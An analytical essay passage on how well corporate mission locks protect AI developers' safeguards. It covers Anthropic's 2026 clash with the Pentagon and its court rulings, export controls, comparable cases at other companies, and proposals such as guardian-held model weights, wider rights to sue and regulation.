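Anthropic's founders and trustees can outvote any investor, but a government does not need votes to give the company orders. A mission lock binds shareholders, directors and trustees, who get their powers from the company's own documents. A government's powers do not come from those documents, which have force only because its courts enforce them. Delaware directors who knowingly make their company break the law breach their duty of loyalty, so they have to obey a valid order even when it conflicts with the purpose in the charter.

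Suppose an army at war orders a year's output from Larkwell, the fictional water filter maker, under an emergency law. The clause about selling to rural clinics still stands, and the foundation can't use its veto over amendments because nobody has proposed one. Managers who kept supplying the clinics might go to prison.

East Germany took Zeiss's factories in 1948, but governments can also press a company without seizing its property. A government that is a customer can withdraw its contracts, though the company then loses only that income. A blacklist does more damage because other customers are also told to stop buying. Export controls cut off customers abroad. An investigation takes up managers' time and exposes internal documents, even if it ends without charges. A minister can use a compulsory order to make a company supply something or to stop it from carrying out its own decisions.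 A government can also take a special share, like those founders give to a friendly foundation, that lets it veto decisions under the company's charter.

The best-known source of compulsory orders in the United States is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Another section, added in 1988, lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

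### The Pentagon's demand

Between February and June 2026, Anthropic faced a contract withdrawal, a blacklist, the threat of a compulsory order, and export controls. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms on which the Pentagon used Claude. Pentagon users could analyze foreign intelligence with Claude and use it in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

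In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording added to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The company said dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded."

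The Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier having a say, and on February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it.

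The Pentagon had some grounds for concern. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called for permission in real time, which is hard to do in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, though Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. But a department with no plans to cross the two lines would have lost little by leaving them in the contract, where they had been for about two years.

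Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

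A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it had the power to do so. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject such an order if the customer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier does not make. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were regular terms. If it had lost that argument, its public benefit purpose would not have helped. The act shields companies from damages for whatever they do to comply, so shareholders who thought obeying betrayed the mission would probably have had no claim.

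### Two designations and two rulings

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued in two courts on March 9. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length from the second ruling compared here.

| | Defense procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
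| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
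| Result | Set aside | Upheld |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the government's evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban, in which he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat. The government later dropped this claim, since Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

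The majority in Washington focused on future versions of Claude instead. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon cannot use an old one forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

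Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against sabotage. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's concern applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that also fits the models of Anthropic's competitors. Still, the 2018 law is worded more broadly than the other law, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that other law.

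The war with Iran also helped the government. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case ran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

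Under the two rulings, as of December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. But Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors' other business with Anthropic. Those measures threatened far more of Anthropic's income. Anthropic had told Lin's court that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with doubts.

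On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on November 20.

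### The export controls

The measure Anthropic faced in June was harder to fight. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Within days the Commerce Department barred foreign access to them, which forced the company to shut both down. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never told the company why it had imposed them.

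There is no proof that the controls were punishment for the February refusal. Weak safeguards on a model that is very good at hacking would be a sound reason to act, and the department relented in less than three weeks. But the same procedure would suit a government that did want to punish a company, because the company can hardly rebut a reason it has not been given.

American export law also exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, including the test for arbitrary decisions that helped Anthropic win before Lin. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but the June shutdown lasted about as long as the 17 days between the company's earlier lawsuit and Lin's first injunction, which was quick for a court.

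### Would an ordinary company have refused?

Anthropic's charter did not change during the dispute, control stayed where it was, and the company kept its two limits. The lock therefore passes all three tests, but it may not explain much of the outcome, because Amodei conducted the negotiations and announced the refusal, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors were not yet a majority. That same month, the same leaders under the same structure dropped the promise to pause training.

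The safe harbor in the PBC statute gave Anthropic's directors some legal protection. But directors of an ordinary Delaware company also have wide discretion, and they could have defended the same refusal as a way to protect the product's reputation or avoid blame for a fatal mistake.

Companies without a mission lock have also refused the government. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to write software that would help the FBI open a dead terrorist's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage lapse after its employees protested. In both cases the leaders were willing to refuse, and no shareholder could overrule them.

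Anthropic's legal structure would have mattered more if its investors had demanded that it give in to the government. Fortune (2026) spoke to six of them in early March and found them divided. Some investors who choose companies for their values filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to a notice on the legal directory Chambers. The founders have held a majority of the general vote since the listing, which would make it even harder for outside shareholders to force the company to back down.

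OpenAI's response is further evidence that corporate structure did not determine the outcome. Its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, a stricter rule than Anthropic's. Yet it announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and said that its technical safeguards and the contract's wording would prevent mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to staff. A few days later, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added firmer wording on surveillance.

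Elon Musk's xAI, which had given up its benefit corporation status, reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard before the deadline. Google reportedly agreed to a similar standard in April. Microsoft, an ordinary company with large defense contracts, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. Some OpenAI and Google employees also did so in a personal capacity, as *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) explains.

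Competition also reduces what a refusal achieves. The Pentagon had a replacement the same evening, on terms that Anthropic considered weaker. But the refusal may still have affected OpenAI's contract, because OpenAI might not have asked for any limits on surveillance if Anthropic had not made them a public issue.

### A brewer, a chip maker and a steel company

Governments have used some of the same tools on companies outside AI. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and its charter requires it to hold a majority of the brewer's votes. In 2008 Carlsberg gained full control of Baltika, Russia's largest brewer. It decided to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and in June 2023 it signed an agreement to sell Baltika.

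On July 16, before the sale could close, President Putin placed Baltika's shares under the "temporary management" of the federal property agency. A decree from that April allows this for assets whose owners come from "unfriendly" countries. Carlsberg still owned Baltika on paper, but the state installed a former head of Baltika to run it. Carlsberg's chief executive said Russia had stolen the business. The company canceled Baltika's licenses to Carlsberg brands, and that November Russian authorities arrested two Baltika managers.

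In December 2024 Carlsberg sold Baltika to a company owned by two of the brewer's employees, reportedly for about $320 million, and the two sides settled their legal disputes. Nobody challenged the foundation's control of Carlsberg itself, but a lock on a parent company does not stop a government from taking over a subsidiary in its own country.

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, had no mission lock. Its case matters because a minister and a court took control from its Chinese owner, Wingtech, while leaving Wingtech the shares. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe.

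Several Nexperia managers meanwhile went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. In early October it suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. China then blocked exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of Nexperia's chips, and car makers began to run short of them. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after seven weeks. The court's measures remained in force, and the court kept them in place in February 2026 when it ordered a full investigation of the company.

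The Enterprise Chamber could treat shares held by a foundation the same way, however carefully the founder had drafted the foundation's charter. But the court needs well-founded reasons to doubt that a company is being run properly, and it hears both sides, so guardians have more protection there than against a minister acting alone.

The US government has gone furthest in adopting the founders' device, the special share. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, using the takeover section of the Defense Production Act. Trump allowed the $14.9 billion purchase, which closed that June, after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a single golden share.

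The share pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary matters, but without the president's consent US Steel cannot change its name, leave Pittsburgh, move production or jobs abroad, or cut the investment it has promised. The company also needs consent to close certain plants within set periods. Trump holds these powers while he is president, and they then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

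In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly told the company that the government would use its special share, and US Steel reversed the decision. Foundation vetoes rarely reach so far into daily operations. The government's share protected jobs, as intended, but its holder, like the attorney general who stopped the sale of Hershey, is a politician with elections to think about. If a government held a similar share in an AI developer, with a veto over limits on lawful use, it could use the charter to enforce what Hegseth demanded of Anthropic.

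### The democratic objection

Many people would welcome that. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The institute argues that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government, according to *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026). Hegseth said more crudely that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces.

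Even opponents of this administration can see the problem that voters can remove a president but not the trustees of a purpose trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as experts in fields that include national security. A lock strong enough to stop a bad government can also stop a good one, and if one company's models became much better than everyone else's, its trustees could in effect decide which military operations a country was able to carry out.

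The Society for the Rule of Law, a group of lawyers, answers that a company may set the terms of its product and the government may buy a different one. Anthropic acted in line with this. It declined business, offered to help with the transition, and went to court when the government punished it. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The demand for "any lawful use" also came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum, not an act of Congress, and courts are as much a part of a democracy as the executive.

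The institute agrees that a company may criticize the government and decline its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). It objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses after the military has come to depend on that supplier. That is a fair concern, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and a supplier that withdrew without warning could endanger soldiers. A long notice period would address much of it, as would testing each new version before use, which the Pentagon already does.

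Giving the state the final say is also risky. Ernst Abbe trusted a ministry to guard Zeiss's purpose, and in 1933 the Nazis appointed their own commissioner. Founders cannot know what kind of government their guardians will face, so they should let the guardians refuse openly and lawfully, but forbid them to deceive customers or sabotage what the company has sold. If Congress required AI developers to license their models to the military for any lawful use, Anthropic's trustees could support a court challenge or urge the company to stop selling the model. If the challenge failed, the company would have to accept the law or give up the business.

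## Proposals for making AI developers' safeguards harder to break

Much of the damage to AI developers' safeguards so far began inside the companies. Better drafting could help there, though no drafting can protect a charter from a valid government order. Lawyers, campaigners and researchers have proposed remedies for the internal damage, and the companies have already tried some of them in part.

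### Publishing the documents

Outsiders cannot judge a lock while its override clause is secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic disclosed the terms, notes that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to reach the supermajority needed to change the trust. In October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish its trust and voting agreements because the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable models. Anthropic filed the trust agreement later that month with its application to list.

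*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three steps, starting with publication, followed by a contract that lets an outsider stop the company, and then a law. A developer can publish without waiting for its rivals or revealing anything about its technology. It would publish the name of the person responsible for each major decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI's safety committee meets this standard only in part, because the public does not know which models it delayed or when.

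Publishing a lock's legal documents does not bind anyone, and it shows a hostile buyer where the lock is weak. But a serious buyer usually sees the documents during negotiations anyway, while employees and customers do not.

### A wider right to sue

Few outsiders can enforce Anthropic's trust under the filed agreement. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes, excluding the founders' special share, for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the listing price, even a tenth of the shares sold to the public would cost about $8 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also sue, but one of them would probably have committed the breach.

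Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* criticizes Delaware law for not requiring PBCs to measure their public benefit and considers shareholder suits a weak remedy. A broader rule could let employees, an attorney general or named outside groups sue without owning shares. This would help most when a company drifts from its purpose and everyone inside tolerates it.

Rivals could also use the right to sue, as Elon Musk did against OpenAI, and judges would have to decide what benefits humanity. Legislators could reduce both problems by limiting suits to specific promises, such as a promise to get approval before a release, and by letting courts order compliance but not award damages.

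Listing on a stock exchange opens another way to protect safeguards. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announces a report for the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, includes shareholder activism and securities law among the available levers. Investors in a listed company can sue over materially false statements that cost them money, so a company risks a lawsuit if it falsely claims that a committee can halt releases. But courts usually dismiss suits over vague optimism, which gives companies a reason to promise less. At Anthropic, activist shareholders also cannot pass a resolution that the founders oppose.

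Government agencies can act without owning shares. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Guardians with staff, money and information

Directors may neglect safety because they have other priorities or fail to see a danger. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that outside guardians help with conflicts of interest but may be worse at spotting problems, because they know less about the product than its makers.

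Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. A committee would still need its own experts and a budget that managers could not cut during a dispute.

Meta has tried something similar with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta made the board independent by putting an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for it. In the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), the company commits that it intends to follow the board's decisions on individual posts. But the board's powers did not extend to Meta's policies, so when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticize the change afterward.

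Outside evaluators may provide better information. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised these evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Evaluators can warn about a release but not stop it. If they reported directly to Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee, which can act on the warnings, those bodies would no longer depend on managers to pass them on.

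Sharma also proposes that boards specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and require written reasons for an override before the release goes ahead. Boards would budget for a 90-day delay and set penalties for managers who bypass a safeguard. Anthropic could afford such a delay, since 90 days of its spending commitments come to roughly $17 billion, about a seventh of what it raised in November.

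Anthropic's trustees already have one direct power under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. But the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway, which is the argument companies in a race are most tempted to use.

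Two Harvard scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, think that strengthening such guardians is a mistake. According to their abstract on LexBlog, companies had let self-appointed guardians override investors only once before, at Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. That count seems too low, because Novo Nordisk's foundation largely chooses its own board and outvotes the company's outside investors. But the foundation also owns more than a quarter of the shares, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it loses money when the other investors do. Fried and Reiter's warning therefore has some force. Better information would reduce guardians' mistakes, but it would not stop them from pursuing their own causes. Having an outside body appoint some of the trustees could help with that.

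### Separate boards

Only two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the PBC's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Requiring a majority of the Foundation's directors to be separate from the PBC's board would mean replacing four of the nine who now hold both seats.

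A separate board can know too little about the business, however. According to Helen Toner, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI has since partly addressed this problem by having Paul Christiano, who sits only on the foundation's board, attend the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He can hear the managers' plans without taking on a director's duty to shareholders.

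### Employee votes

OpenAI's employees decided the 2023 dispute without a formal vote. Some observers of Anthropic have suggested giving more weight to small shareholders such as current and former employees, who may care more about safety than Amazon or Google does.

Employees have their own financial interest in the company, though, and the effect of their votes depends on whether those votes replace the guardians' consent or are required in addition to it. At Anthropic, employee votes can replace it if the founders agree. If the rules instead required both the trustees' consent and a two-thirds vote of employees by secret ballot, employees could protect the trust from the founders but could not help abolish it over the trustees' objection. Letting former employees vote would add voters whom managers cannot fire, although current staff could still threaten to leave under any of these rules.

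### Putting the models in the guardians' hands

Weiss argues that control depends on more than formal votes. Investors and partners who supply money or computing power can pressure even guardians with perfect motives if refusing would cause the company to fail. Guardians would have more bargaining power if they owned something the company could not do without.

Larkwell, the imaginary water filter maker, could transfer its filter patent to the foundation, which would license it back for as long as the company sold filters to clinics at cost. If the managers broke that promise, the foundation could end the license. The promise would also be safer in a bankruptcy, because American courts generally do not let a bankrupt company pass on a nonexclusive patent license without the patent owner's consent. A buyer would have to negotiate with the foundation. The Mozilla Foundation has a milder version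 of this arrangement. It owns the trademarks used by the subsidiary that makes the Firefox browser.

An AI developer's guardians could own its model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, and license them to the company. But weights lose their value within months as better models appear, and the guardians would not control the staff and computers needed to make new ones. They would also be very reluctant to end the license, because doing so would cut off every customer at once.

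A contract could avoid some of this by covering every future model automatically and letting the guardians withhold any individual new one. The guardians would then have a veto over releases, backed by their ownership of the models. This would still be difficult to enforce, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Lenders might also refuse to finance a company that does not own its main product.

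### Promises to a regulator

OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's consent, which makes the agreement harder to withdraw from than any policy the company adopts alone. Anthropic could sign a similar agreement, promising to pause and not to withdraw that promise without the state's approval. But it has little reason to do so unless it plans a restructuring that the state could block.

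California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause promise in February 2026. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The stricter rules that OpenAI has since requested would add shutdown controls. A law that set minimum requirements for these frameworks would bind competitors equally, which would weaken the argument that one company's restraint only helps its rivals.

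### A second home abroad

The western Zeiss foundation survived because its managers could continue under another government. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, had prepared to do the same. As Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, Philips moved its legal seat to the Dutch colony of Curaçao, and an American trust held its US business. The occupiers ran the factories in Eindhoven, but they could not claim to represent the company abroad.

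An AI developer could give a foundation in another country the right to veto changes to its charter. A government that installed its own trustees at home would then still need the foundation's consent to change the charter. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments can regulate only within their borders, and most of a developer's staff and computers may be in one country. US export controls also limit what a developer can send abroad. Officials might even treat the foreign foundation as a security risk. They would have less reason to if it could only veto charter changes and had no access to the technology, but the veto would then protect only the charter's text.

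### Corporate form or regulation

Many scholars doubt that any of these devices can withstand financial pressure. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarizes five lessons that Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, drew from OpenAI's crisis. He argues that a company serious about its social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives, and he expects even creative structures to struggle against the profit motive. Lévesque similarly found that leading developers put money first whatever their legal structure.

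Weiss makes this case in the most detail, and he also doubts profit caps like the one OpenAI removed. A cap does little to restrain an investor that mainly wants early access to technology or a customer for its own products. It may also weaken investors' support for safety, since people who cannot share in large future gains have less reason to give up present income for it. He warns that unusual structures can drive away capital and talent. Anthropic's successful listing suggests that a leading developer can cope with this, though a small startup might find it harder to raise money.

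Even a perfect mission lock on one developer does not restrain its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. An industry agreement could solve this, but companies risk breaking antitrust law if they directly share even safety information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends using a government or private body as an intermediary.

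Defenders of corporate locks reply that regulation does not last either. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The table compares that order with other safeguards. The figure for xAI, Musk's AI company, comes from Gadinis (2026).

| Safeguard | Who ended it | How long it lasted |
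|---|---|---|
| Federal order on reporting safety tests | The next president | 15 months |
| Delaware's two-thirds vote for dropping a public benefit | The state legislature | 7 years |
| Rupert Murdoch's undertakings on The Times | A government minister | 41 years |
| xAI's benefit corporation status | The company | About 1 year |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Its managers and board | About 2½ years |
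| OpenAI's profit caps | The company, after two attorneys general agreed not to object | About 6½ years |

All six safeguards ended, so they cannot show how long a typical one lasts. But they suggest that the number of people who must agree to a repeal matters more than whether the safeguard is public or private. One president could cancel an order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature.

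Regulators can also come under the influence of the companies they supervise. The Berkman Klein Center's *Smoke and Mirrors?* (2025) presents another paper by Lévesque, about who controls AI regulation, that recommends building the public sector's own capacity. An agency that depends on developers for expertise has much the same problem as a trustee who depends on managers.

The case for regulation is stronger when competition is the problem, because only a common rule can bind every developer. A corporate lock is more useful when a government relaxes its rules. If a company has made the same promise in its charter and under a statute, repealing the statute leaves the charter in force, so managers still need the guardians' consent to drop the promise.
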